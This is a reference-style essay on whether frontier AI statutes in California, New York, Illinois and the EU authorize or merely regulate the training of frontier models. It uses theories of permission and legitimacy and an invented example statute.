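# Whether frontier AI laws authorize or legitimize the development they regulate

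## The laws in question and the meaning of permission, authorization and legitimacy

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place duties on the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence models, because of the harm those models could do. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the European Union's much broader AI Act contains rules with similar aims. Developers must, for example, document how they manage risk and report serious incidents. It is less clear whether a legislature that regulates the building of such models has thereby decided that companies may build them. Whether or not it has, the laws' effect on how acceptable the building looks to the public is also unclear.

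In an interview on the CBS News programme *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper told Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that "Nobody has voted on this", meaning the social change that AI companies were bringing about. Amodei agreed and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei answered that no one had. Townhall (2026) prints the fullest wording of the exchange but leaves out a remark reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, where Amodei said this discomfort was one reason he had always argued for regulation.

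The interview was broadcast on 16 November 2025, not in November 2026, as Townhall's column of 30 November 2026 has it. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), published on Wednesday 19 November, dates the broadcast to the previous Sunday, and Rogelberg also places it in November 2025. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* is consistent with that date. It puts Anthropic's value at $183 billion, whereas Rogelberg gives a valuation of $380 billion by February 2026. It also treats as the previous week's news a report that hackers backed by China had used the company's model, Claude. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* covers a different interview, which CNN broadcast in September 2026.

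When Cooper made his remark on 16 November 2025, the EU's AI Act had been in force for more than a year, New York's legislature had passed its frontier AI bill, and California's governor had signed one seven weeks earlier. Either Cooper and Amodei overlooked the votes on these measures or they did not think that a vote on safety rules was a vote on "this". Two later commentaries disagree about whether to hold a vote on AI development itself, but neither treats the existing statutes as such a vote. Townhall argues that nobody should hold one, because markets and representative government already check the companies. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate democratic process would have begun with whether to build the technology at all.

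### Frontier models, and who counts as a frontier developer

The American laws build on the idea of a foundation model. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, New York defines this as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a range of tasks. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on foundation models. In both New York and California, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. To perform that many, 100,000 processors each doing 10^15 operations a second would need a little under twelve days.

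Compute, the usual name for this quantity, is a stand-in for capability, which concerns legislators but which nobody can measure before a model exists. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take, since it has to pay for the processors, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. But better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can miss models that would have worried the legislators who chose it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the total also includes compute used later for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions as the technology changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

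Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a developer with annual gross revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and carries the heavier duties, while a smaller company that trains an equally powerful model carries fewer. The revenue test identifies firms that can afford compliance, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's model any safer. New York's original bill covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) records the agreement to replace that measure with the $500 million revenue test. The EU applies its strictest model rules without a revenue test of this kind, presuming that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

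Developing a model and offering it to the public are separate steps. In training, a developer runs a very large body of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The company can then use the model internally, whether or not customers ever get it. For example, CBS News reported in 2025 that Claude was helping to write 90% of Anthropic's computer code. Release, which the statutes call deployment, happens when people outside the company get access.

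Frontier development means training the most capable general-purpose models and using them internally, as distinct from releasing them. A rule about release may not resolve any question about development. The Future of Privacy Forum describes California's law as focused on deployment, although companies must also assess the catastrophic risks of internal use. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety measures before training began, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

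### The four laws in December 2026

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted the AI Act in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Most of the act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring, but one chapter covers general-purpose models however they are used. That chapter has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

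California's legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, making California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety. The law has applied since January 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) took longer to enact. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the Attorney General announced a unit for AI enforcement.

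Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the bill as enrolled on 29 May 2026, meaning that both chambers had passed it in final form. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it goes further than the two earlier state laws by requiring developers to hire independent auditors. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when its whistleblower and disclosure duties start, but the duties to keep a safety framework and undergo audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

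So in December 2026 developers are answerable only under the EU and California rules. Congress has not enacted a comparable law. Davis Wright Tremaine nonetheless considers the three state laws a national standard in practice, because they closely resemble one another and the large developers operate in all three states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common core.

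### Three kinds of permission

Saying that a company "may" train a frontier model can mean several things, which a simpler example helps to distinguish. Suppose a woman sells coffee from a cart in a town square, and the town has no rule about carts. She may sell there only because nothing forbids it. She has a bare permission, which philosophers also call a weak permission. She must obey the ordinary law on fraud and food poisoning like everyone else, but no official has ever considered whether carts should be in the square, so if the council bans them next month, it will not be reversing an earlier decision in her favour.

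Suppose instead that the council passes a bylaw that prohibits selling from a cart without a licence and allows licence holders to trade in the square until noon. Once the seller has her licence, she has an express, or strong, permission, because a lawmaker has enacted a rule that allows what she does. The bylaw also contains an approval requirement, which is a prohibition that applies until a public body clears the applicant. Express permission does not depend on licensing, since the council could have enacted a rule that anyone may sell coffee in the square. Either way, the seller can point to a decision that allows her to sell, but the next council may repeal the bylaw and a higher authority may override it.

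Some years later the state legislature passes a law letting licensed sellers trade in every town and forbidding towns to ban or restrict them. The seller now has a protected permission. When a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one in this way, lawyers call it preemption. Her cart and licence are the same as before, but residents who want the square clear must now persuade the state legislature instead of their own council.

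Another version of the story is closer to the frontier AI laws and harder to classify. The council never licenses anyone and passes only a hygiene bylaw, which requires cart sellers to keep their milk cold, post their prices and report any case of poisoning. No clause permits carts to trade. One can hold that the sellers still have only a bare permission, now with duties attached, or that the council has accepted the carts by regulating how they store milk.

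### Authorization, legitimacy and legitimation

An activity is democratically authorized, and not merely permitted, when a body that answers to voters and could have refused it decides to allow it. A licence from a privately owned market hall does not qualify, because voters cannot remove the owner. A council's vote in favour of carts does not qualify either if the state has already taken away the council's power to ban them. The council with the hygiene bylaw is harder to classify. It answered to voters and could have refused, but if its members debated only milk temperatures, it is doubtful that they decided anything about the trade itself.

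In political philosophy, a power or an activity is legitimate if it is rightful, meaning that it meets some moral or political standard, and a whole population can be mistaken about whether it does. Sociologists often use "legitimacy" for the belief that a power or activity is rightful. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, for example, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) follows the political theorist David Beetham in treating legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. To keep the senses apart, "legitimacy" can refer to rightfulness itself, and "legitimation" to any process that leads people to regard a power or activity as rightful, whether or not it is.

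Abiri argues that people who write about AI governance mistake good performance for authority. An AI system may pursue sensible objectives and pass every safety test, and the people living under it may still ask by what right someone chose those objectives. His main evidence is social media, where platforms gave the public far greater means to speak and organise, yet users kept asking why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. The companies responded by imitating public institutions. Meta, for instance, set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its content decisions and gives reasons. Abiri thinks such arrangements can win acceptance for how a company moderates speech but cannot show why the company should hold that power.

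Abiri's argument has to be extended to cover frontier development, because it is mostly about AI systems that already govern people, by ranking what they read or sorting their applications. A company training a model is not yet governing anyone in that sense. Abiri does count frontier developers among the private rule-makers, because the principles they write for their models affect speech and access to information around the world. The distinction between how and why also still applies, since a safety law could satisfy people about how a company trains its models without addressing why it is allowed to train them.

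Abiri sees law as part of the remedy. He wants public bodies to make the rules for AI in forums that a political community already recognises as its own, of which legislatures are the obvious example. He also wants people to be able to follow the reasons for the rules and have a real chance to contest the outcome, though he accepts that law cannot create trust. But if people defer to rules because a legislature made them, they may also defer to the activity the rules govern, including parts of it that legislators never voted on.

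Similarly, the coffee seller in the town square might pass her milk inspection and hang the certificate on her cart. Customers take it as a sign that the council approves of carts, although the inspector only checked a refrigerator. The certificate has legitimized the carts without authorizing them. Authorization can also occur without legitimation, as when the council licenses carts by a one-vote margin after a bitter debate and half the town goes on resenting them. If it then emerged that councillors had taken bribes, most people would say that the trade lacked legitimacy even though it had express permission.

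In his reply to Cooper, Amodei barely touched on these distinctions. He objected that a few people were making the decisions and gave this as a reason for regulation. Regulation can limit what those people decide, but it does not necessarily supply the vote that Cooper found missing. Amodei does not appear to think the problem is solved. In September 2026, with California's law in force and New York's signed, he was still uneasy that a private company was building the technology, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports. He suggested some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments and opposed a complete ban.

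There are four main answers to what the frontier AI laws do:

- They authorize frontier development, because a legislature that sets terms for an activity it could have forbidden has chosen to allow it.
- They only regulate development, which remains under a bare permission because no legislature decided whether it should happen.
- They legitimize development without authorizing it, because people take public supervision for public approval.
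- They came too late to authorize it, because earlier law, such as the general law of companies and property, had already done so.

Someone can think that the laws only regulate AI development and also that they legitimize it, since the first claim is about what legislators decided and the second is about what the public believes. Statutory text and legislative debates can help show whether a legislature made a choice, but showing that the laws legitimize development requires evidence of how people respond to them.

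## Theory: whether regulating an activity amounts to authorizing it

According to the argument that frontier AI laws authorize frontier development, the legislature permitted the building of these models by regulating it, and this permission is a democratic authorization because the legislature answers to voters. The argument has some intuitive appeal, since it would be odd to write rules for something one meant to prevent.

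Yet legislatures regularly write such rules. Many countries require a driver who hits a pedestrian to stop and help, and nobody reads that duty as permission to hit pedestrians. The United States taxes the profits of illegal businesses. In both cases the legislature attaches a duty to an act and leaves other laws to determine whether the act is legal. A legislature can therefore regulate an activity without permitting it and, for different reasons, permit an activity without authorizing it.

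### From regulating to permitting

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished weak from strong permission in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963). He had once accepted the common view that permission is simply the absence of a prohibition. He gave it up partly because nobody can list every possible act, since new kinds of act appear as people acquire skills and change their institutions. His example was drunkenness, which he thought was impossible until someone discovered how to distil alcohol. People could already get drunk on wine, but his general point still holds. A lawgiver may consider whether to order, permit or prohibit a new act once it appears, but there will always be many acts the lawgiver has never considered.

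If a lawgiver's rules do not cover an act, the act is only weakly permitted, and von Wright does not count this permission as a norm. An act is strongly permitted if the rules cover it and do not forbid it. Von Wright says this means, roughly, that the lawgiver has considered the act and decided to permit it.

Training a frontier model is a new kind of act in this sense. No legislator in 1990 had a view on computations of 10^26 operations, and the first companies to train large language models did so under a bare permission. Frontier AI statutes have since imposed duties on the companies that train the largest models. It may seem to follow that training now has strong permission, because the rules cover it and do not forbid it.

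Whether regulating an activity authorizes it depends on which act the rules require or permit. Von Wright separates the content of a norm, which is what someone must or may do, from its condition of application, which is the situation in which the norm applies. If a mother tells her son to shut the window when it starts raining, the content is shutting the window and the condition is rain. If a rule says that anyone who trains a frontier model must report serious incidents, the content is reporting and the condition is training the model.

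One way to test whether a statute permits an activity is to add a clause that forbids the activity altogether. If the result is a contradiction, the original text contained a permission. A duty to stop after hitting a pedestrian is consistent with a ban on hitting pedestrians. Likewise, a duty to report incidents during training is consistent with a ban on training, although the duty would rarely apply under the ban. But a clause allowing a developer to train once it has filed a safety plan would contradict the ban.

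The check concerns only the words of the statute, and people also rely on context. Drivers on a road with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour correctly assume that they may drive at 40. The sign only forbids going faster than 50, but drivers also know that the state built the road for cars and licensed them to drive. By contrast, a law that imposes heavier penalties for selling drugs near a school gives nobody permission to sell them elsewhere. Reading a permission into a set of duties therefore requires support from outside those duties.

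Defenders of the inference can draw on von Wright's view that a lawgiver may grant a strong permission without being aware of it, because the permission follows logically from other rules. An order to train a model, for example, would imply permission to train it. He also considers legal systems with a general rule that permits every act or forbearance no other rule forbids, and he treats that rule as a real permissive norm. In a system with such a rule, companies have a strong permission to train frontier models and had it before any frontier AI law existed.

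But a general rule of this kind gives the same permission to whistle, or to do whatever people invent next year, without the lawgiver having considered any of these acts. Strong permission in the logician's sense can therefore exist where nobody has made a decision about the activity, whereas democratic authorization requires such a decision.

Philosophers also dispute whether strong permission is distinct from the absence of a prohibition. In *Directives and Norms* (1968), Alf Ross argues against von Wright that permission can be defined as the negation of obligation. On this view, a clause allowing developers to train models means only that they have no duty to refrain. Zirk-Sadowski, in *The Normative Permission and Legal Utterances*, argues that one can do without permissive norms only by taking a reduced view of what norms do. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) finds that von Wright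 worried both that permission might reduce to obligation and that logical permission alone might not amount to full permission in a social setting. The dispute matters less for frontier AI laws than it may appear to, because even if Ross is right, one can still ask whether legislators considered imposing a duty to refrain and chose not to.

Åqvist (2008) takes from the Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin a distinction between a norm, by which an authority permits something, and a statement reporting that the authority's rules permit it. The sentence "you may train frontier models in California" could come from a legislator granting permission or from a lawyer describing the law to a client. The lawyer can be right even if no legislator ever thought about the matter. Someone who mistakes the lawyer's sentence for the legislator's will move from "this is permitted"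 to "the legislature permitted this" without noticing that the meaning has changed.

### When silence counts as assent

Someone who accepts that a statute imposes only duties may still say that the legislators assented to development by letting it continue. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined this kind of reasoning in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He was criticizing the theory, associated with the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, that all law consists of a sovereign's orders. Customs can have the force of law even if no sovereign ordered them, so the theory's defenders held that the sovereign orders them tacitly by not interfering when courts enforce them.

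Hart tests the idea that silence can express a wish on a favorable case. A sergeant orders his men to do certain chores and punishes those who refuse. The general learns of this and lets it continue, although the sergeant would have obeyed an order to stop. Hart argues that the general's silence does not necessarily express a wish that the men do the chores. The general may only have wanted to placate a valued subordinate, and may have hoped that the men would find a way out of the work. To infer a wish from his silence, we would need evidence that he knew of the orders, had time to consider them and decided to do nothing. Hart thinks we can rarely say this of a modern state's legislature, and still more rarely of its electorate.

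Hart was discussing tacit orders, which are harder to establish than tacit permission. To show that the general ordered the chores, one must show that he wanted the men to do them, not just that he was content to let them continue. A legislature could likewise permit frontier development without wanting it. It would still need to know about the development and have the time and power to stop it, because its silence would not otherwise amount to agreement.

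Hart's main ground for doubt, that legislators seldom turn their attention to customs, is much weaker for frontier AI laws, because a legislature that has defined an activity by the number of operations used in training knows that the activity exists. It is still uncertain whether legislators considered stopping development or only what developers should report.

The vote on a bill may not settle whether a legislature has authorized the activity it regulates. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 members, 55 would ban frontier development if they could, 20 want it to continue under safety duties and 25 want no rules. The only bill before them imposes safety duties. The 55 vote for it because they prefer some control to none, and it passes 75 to 25. In a second chamber, 5 members would support a ban, 70 want safety duties and 25 want no rules. The same bill passes there by the same margin. A ban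 would have passed 55 to 45 in the first chamber and failed 95 to 5 in the second. Development would have stayed lawful whether or not the bill passed, so the result cannot show whether members wanted to allow it.

Leaving the statute alone for ten years does not turn it into an authorization either. In *Sovereign and Subject*, another chapter of the same book, Hart discusses a woman whom an English court convicted in 1944 of telling fortunes in breach of the Witchcraft Act of 1735. Thomas Hobbes, and later Jeremy Bentham and Austin, held that such laws survive because the present sovereign tacitly wills them to continue. Hart objects that courts apply an unrepealed Victorian statute and disregard one that Parliament repealed under Edward VII without asking what today's Parliament tacitly wishes. Old statutes remain in force because officials accept a general rule that makes the enactments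 of past legislatures binding. A law's survival is therefore poor evidence that current legislators have decided anything about it.

### Whether a government can avoid choosing

The American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule would object to the idea of legal silence, because they deny that a government can ever stand aside. They made the argument in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), which considers whether states should execute murderers if executions deter enough other murders. Opponents say that a state which declines to execute merely fails to prevent some killings. Sunstein and Vermeule answer that the distinction between acting and failing to act may make sense for individuals but makes little for governments, because a government always has some policy towards private conduct. When it leaves the conduct alone, it has chosen to permit it rather than prohibit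 it.

Applied to AI, the argument is that a legislature can ban frontier development, license it, tax it, subsidize it, attach duties to it or ignore it, and that each of these is a choice. Officials who chose to attach duties therefore cannot say that they had no policy on whether companies should build the models.

The American economist and lawyer Robert Hale had earlier shown how much a government does even when people think it is doing nothing. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he considered a worker with no money or land. The worker must accept an employer's terms because he needs food that belongs to other people, and the police enforce the law against taking it. The seemingly private bargain therefore depends on public force, which gives owners much of their power over those who own nothing. Morrison (2016), replying to Hart in *Law Is the Command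 of the Sovereign*, similarly argues that even contract law must ultimately be understood as commands backed by force.

A frontier developer relies on the same kind of public support. Property law keeps other people from using its processors. Courts enforce its contracts with electricity suppliers, investors and engineers, and trade-secret law protects the weights of its models. If protesters occupy its data centre, the police remove them. On Hale's view, it is misleading to describe such a company as acting without the state's involvement.

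Together these arguments make the strongest case for treating a failure to forbid as a choice. They show that a government cannot disclaim responsibility for frontier development just because private companies are doing it. But a government can be responsible for allowing something without authorizing it. If a city cuts its night patrols to pay for a library and burglaries rise, residents can fairly blame the council, but the council has not authorized the burglaries. The burglars can still be arrested, and they could not use the cut in patrols as a legal defence.

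Sunstein and Vermeule anticipate part of this reply. They suggest that the line between authorized and unauthorized conduct becomes obscure when a government formally prohibits something but chooses policies that do little to discourage it. That may be true for counting victims, but the line is as clear as before for deciding what a person may lawfully do or whether the victim can sue. In a reply the same year, *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*, the legal scholar Carol Steiker objected that a state that kills commits a different kind of wrong from one that fails to prevent a private killing. Her point was about execution, but it also shows that governments can be responsible in more than one way.

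Where adultery is lawful, it is a closer comparison to training a model than burglary is, because burglary is a crime and training a model is not. Legislators in those places know that some people cheat on their spouses, but they leave the matter alone because they value privacy, or because policing it would be expensive and unpleasant. They are responsible for this policy and should be able to defend it, but it would be strange to say that they had authorized adultery.

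The argument also fails to show that the frontier AI statutes in particular authorize development. If every policy is a choice and every choice to allow an activity authorizes it, then a state with no frontier AI law has authorized frontier development as fully as California has. Taken this far, Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning supports the view that authorization came before the statutes, as does Hale's account of property and contract.

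That view also has difficulties. The law that protects a developer's processors protects other property too, and nobody enacted it with processors in mind. Much of it is older than the computer. Treating it as a decision about AI would mean that past lawmakers made a choice about an act they could not have imagined, or that present legislators make a tacit choice by not repealing property law. Hart's objections to tacit orders apply fully to the second suggestion. Hale's argument is more useful as evidence of the state's power, because a state that supplies so much of what developers depend on has many ways to refuse them.

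### What commentators on AI want a vote to settle

Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Obsolete post on Amodei's view of democracy, thinks the public has been asked the wrong question. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the "constitution" of written principles that guides Claude. Lovely considers such exercises little more than market research, because the company decides whether to use the answers and participants can only suggest adjustments to a product. He wants to know whether any public would choose, in a citizens' assembly or a referendum, to allow AI systems to improve themselves. He is confident that voters would reject building the technology, but he cites no survey.

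Lovely's argument shows why a vote on rules can miss the question of whether to build frontier AI, but it leaves open when a vote on building should take place. Developers trained a series of models, each somewhat larger or more capable than the last, rather than making a single decision to build. A legislature that had approved the models of 2020 would not, by that vote, have approved those of 2026. A vote on whether to build would therefore have to specify a date and a level of capability.

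Other critics, such as the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuse AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people. An opinion piece in Common Dreams makes a similar complaint about companies building systems that could reorganize work and political power. Consent can mean the agreement of each person whom a technology affects, or a collective decision that binds those who disagreed. No legislature can get every person's agreement, since some will always object. If critics mean a collective decision, a legislature could make one, and the question is whether any has.

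The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) proposes a way to force such a decision. The largest models need data centres, which need specialized chips, land, permits, grid connections, electricity and water. The article describes this dependence as democratic leverage and calls for a moratorium on new facilities for training the largest frontier models until there are enforceable standards for safety, environmental protection and transparency. Enacting the standards would end the moratorium, so legislators who voted for them would also be deciding that construction could resume. They would not be making that decision if they enacted the same standards without a moratorium, because construction would not have been halted.

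In his Townhall column, Dmitri Bolt takes the opposite view of voting. He argues that a society that voted on every invention would stop advancing, because fear tends to outweigh other considerations and most people cannot imagine what does not yet exist. He thinks the market already provides a kind of democracy, since companies learn from it what people want. He also argues that an economy depends on competent decisions, and that a vote can make a decision legitimate without making it competent.

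The market argument works best for products that people can refuse to buy. Customers can drop a chatbot they dislike, but they have no similar control over what a company trains and uses internally. A person who never buys an AI product may still lose a job to one. Markets also give more influence to people with more money, which elections are meant to avoid. Bolt himself says that democracy belongs in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches, and that people need a way to remove a power that fails. If frontier developers are acquiring power over people who are not their customers, his principle seems to cover those developers.

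Abiri offers the most developed account of what law could contribute. He distinguishes thin legality (the outward forms of law, such as published, stable and consistently applied rules) from thick legality (rules that a political community has written for itself). He expects thin legality to make AI governance look more acceptable fairly quickly. He cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that legal form alone raised the perceived legitimacy even of online censorship, though less than signs of fair treatment did. He also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organizations publish policies and hold consultations that constrain nothing.

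Thick legality is supposed to supply the authority that legal form alone cannot. In one version, which Abiri calls public constitutional AI, a public body would write a model's constitution instead of the company. The document would state the model's purposes, the areas closed to it and the trade-offs it should make between values, and the public could amend it. Authority would then rest with the public body that wrote the rules rather than the firm that applied them.

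Whether public authorship of the rules extends to the activity they govern depends on which decisions the public may make. If an assembly receives a finished model and may decide only how it behaves, it authors the model's conduct but not its existence. If the assembly may also prohibit an entire class of models and chooses not to, it shares in authorizing their development. Abiri's proposal is compatible with either arrangement. A law that lets a developer write its own safety framework does not give the public authorship even of the rules, because the legislature has written only the requirement to have a framework.

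### Five tests of authorization

The following five tests are this reference's own synthesis. None of the authors discussed here proposes them as a set, and some would reject one or more of them.

- Question: was the choice to allow or refuse frontier development before the legislature? This test combines Hart's requirement that a silent superior must have considered the matter with Lovely's complaint that the public is asked only about adjustments. Hearings, rejected amendments and rival bills are better evidence than a final vote, as the two imaginary chambers show.
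- Power: could the legislature have refused effectively? Hart's general could have stopped the sergeant. A legislature may lack the legal power to refuse, because a constitution or a higher level of government has put the matter beyond its reach. It may also have the legal power and find that developers simply move elsewhere. Control over land, electricity and chips counts in favour of power.
- Act: does the text permit or protect development, or only attach duties to it? The check of adding a ban and looking for a contradiction applies here. Von Wright's distinction between kinds of strong permission also helps. A lawgiver who merely tolerates an act promises no protection from other people, whereas one who also forbids others to hinder it grants what he calls a right. If the lawgiver orders others to make the act possible, he calls the result a claim. A law obliging an electricity company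 to supply a training centre would be an example.
- Scope: does the decision reach training and internal use at the capability levels now at issue? Since new kinds of act keep appearing, permission for an earlier kind need not cover a later one. A decision about selling chatbots may not cover training, and a decision about the models of 2024 may not cover much more capable successors.
- Revisability: can the decision be withdrawn? Bolt's defence of democracy rests partly on the ability to remove a power that fails. Withdrawal may be legally impossible, or possible only for a distant body, or lawful but useless because the effects are permanent.

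Some tests matter more than others. Democratic authorization means deciding to allow something one could have refused, so a law that fails the question, power or act test does not authorize development at all. A law that fails the scope test may authorize something else. A law that fails the revisability test can still authorize development, because a legislature can validly make a decision that its successors cannot undo, but today's voters would have less reason to regard that decision as theirs.

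Von Wright's account of toleration points to another difficulty with revisability. He thinks a lawgiver who tolerates an act may be either stating an intention not to interfere or promising not to, and that only the promise is a norm. A company that has spent billions on data centres will prefer to interpret toleration as a promise. Legislatures can usually repeal their statutes however companies have interpreted them, but the more a permission resembles a promise, the harder it is to withdraw without compensation or protest.

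### An invented statute

Suppose a state called Marlow has two large data centres where companies train frontier models. Its legislature votes 75 to 25 to pass a Model Safety Reporting Act with four clauses. Clause 1 requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety plan before offering the model to the public. Clause 2 requires the same developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Clause 3 sets fines of up to $1 million for breaking either rule. Clause 4 is a savings clause, which leaves all other duties and prohibitions under state and local law intact.

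The hearings dealt with the reporting deadline and the size of the fines. The act fails the question test because no member proposed an amendment to stop training, and nobody had introduced a rival bill to do so. It does better on power, since Marlow's constitution does not prevent a ban, and a ban would have stopped training at the two data centres. But the companies might have moved the work to another state, and Marlow could not have protected its residents from models trained there.

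The statute fails the act test. Its clauses impose duties and penalties, and a fifth clause banning all training above the threshold would not contradict any of them. It is also weak on scope, because a company has to publish its plan only when it offers a model to the public. A developer that trains a model and uses it privately only has to report incidents. The statute passes the revisability test, because the legislature can repeal or tighten it by an ordinary majority, but this does not change the verdict, since there is no authorization to withdraw. Marlow regulates frontier development without authorizing it, and companies continue to train under a bare permission.

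A revised clause 1 forbids anyone to train a model above the threshold until the state's safety office has approved a plan, and then allows the developer to train the model and use it internally. Clauses 2, 3 and 4 stay the same. This approval requirement changes the result on act, because a developer with an approval can point to words that permit the training, and an added clause banning all training would contradict them. The decision also covers training and internal use, but only for models above the threshold. If better methods later produced equally capable models with fewer operations than the threshold, companies could train those under a bare permission.

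The question test also gives a different result. Members now vote on a prohibition with an exception for approved training, and deleting the exception would leave a ban. Some who wanted a ban may still have voted for the bill as the best they could get, so the debates remain relevant, but no member could claim that the bill concerned only reporting. The legislature still has the power to repeal the act, but companies that have built in reliance on an approval will resist repeal more strongly than before. Under this version, Marlow has democratically authorized the training within the state that its safety office approves.

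A stricter law that requires developers to get approval gives them a better claim to democratic approval than one that only requires them to report. A company that successfully lobbies to replace an approval requirement with a reporting duty gains freedom of action, but it loses an official decision it could have cited as approval of its work.

Suppose finally that Marlow keeps the original clause 1 but changes clause 4 to forbid any town or county to ban or restrict the training of frontier models. The state still licenses nobody, but if a town votes to close the local data centre, the company can go to court and win. The company therefore has a protected permission against the towns, and the members who voted for the clause decided that local voters may not refuse training. They did not decide that the state itself should allow it, and they could ban it in the next session.

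## The text of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's member states are in a similar position to the towns in Marlow. A member state may want to restrict frontier development, but the EU has already legislated on AI and may have removed the state's power to do so. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies in every member state without further national legislation. Its rules for general-purpose models impose duties on the companies that supply them but do not license anyone to build them. The text therefore gives developers little express permission. It is harder to determine whether it protects the bare permission they already have.

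The act treats models and AI systems separately. A system is roughly a product that people can use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component that makes it work. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks in many products. Chapter V covers these models. Most other chapters cover systems, and some of the passages that seem most relevant to authorization mention only systems.

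### From the training run to the market

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act presumes when its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time or from others with an equivalent impact. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sell it in Europe. With 10,000 processors that each do 10^15 operations a second, training will take about five weeks and pass the threshold on the twelfth day.

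The company must then notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has reserved 10,000 processors for five weeks already knows that its model will meet the condition, so the two weeks may run out before training begins. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* says the legislators chose this rule because developers plan their training runs and allocate computing resources in advance.

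The notice informs the Commission and does not request its approval. The company may add arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects them, the only result is that the model stays in the category and the company keeps the duties that go with it. Article 52 sets no waiting period before release. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a listed model has not necessarily passed any inspection. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider.

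Article 53 requires the company to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, which the Commission's AI Office can ask to see. The company must also give information to firms that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Because this model carries systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the company to evaluate it, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the company must evaluate the model before first placing it on the market, but may do the testing itself.

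The company then decides whether the results are good enough, and officials can only review that decision afterwards. The duty still limits what the company may release, because releasing a model with a systemic risk that the company has found but cannot reduce may breach Article 55.

The Commission's stronger powers come at this later stage. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it. Article 93 lets it ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

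The company does not need permission to train the model or to release it. EU lawmakers do write approval requirements when they want them. In July 2026 they amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). A new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems before release, to verify that they comply and "may be placed on the market". The article applies only to systems that need an outside assessment, which at present means biometric systems and some AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Chapter V contains no such words of express permission for general-purpose models.

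The Commission's inaction on a model may mean only that it lacks evidence or staff, though a provider might still argue that it shows assent. The Commission comes closer than most legislatures to meeting Hart's conditions for inferring assent from silence, because it is notified of a particular model and has the power to act against it. But the Commission enforces the act rather than making it, so its silence about one model cannot substitute for a decision on frontier development that the Parliament and the Council never made.

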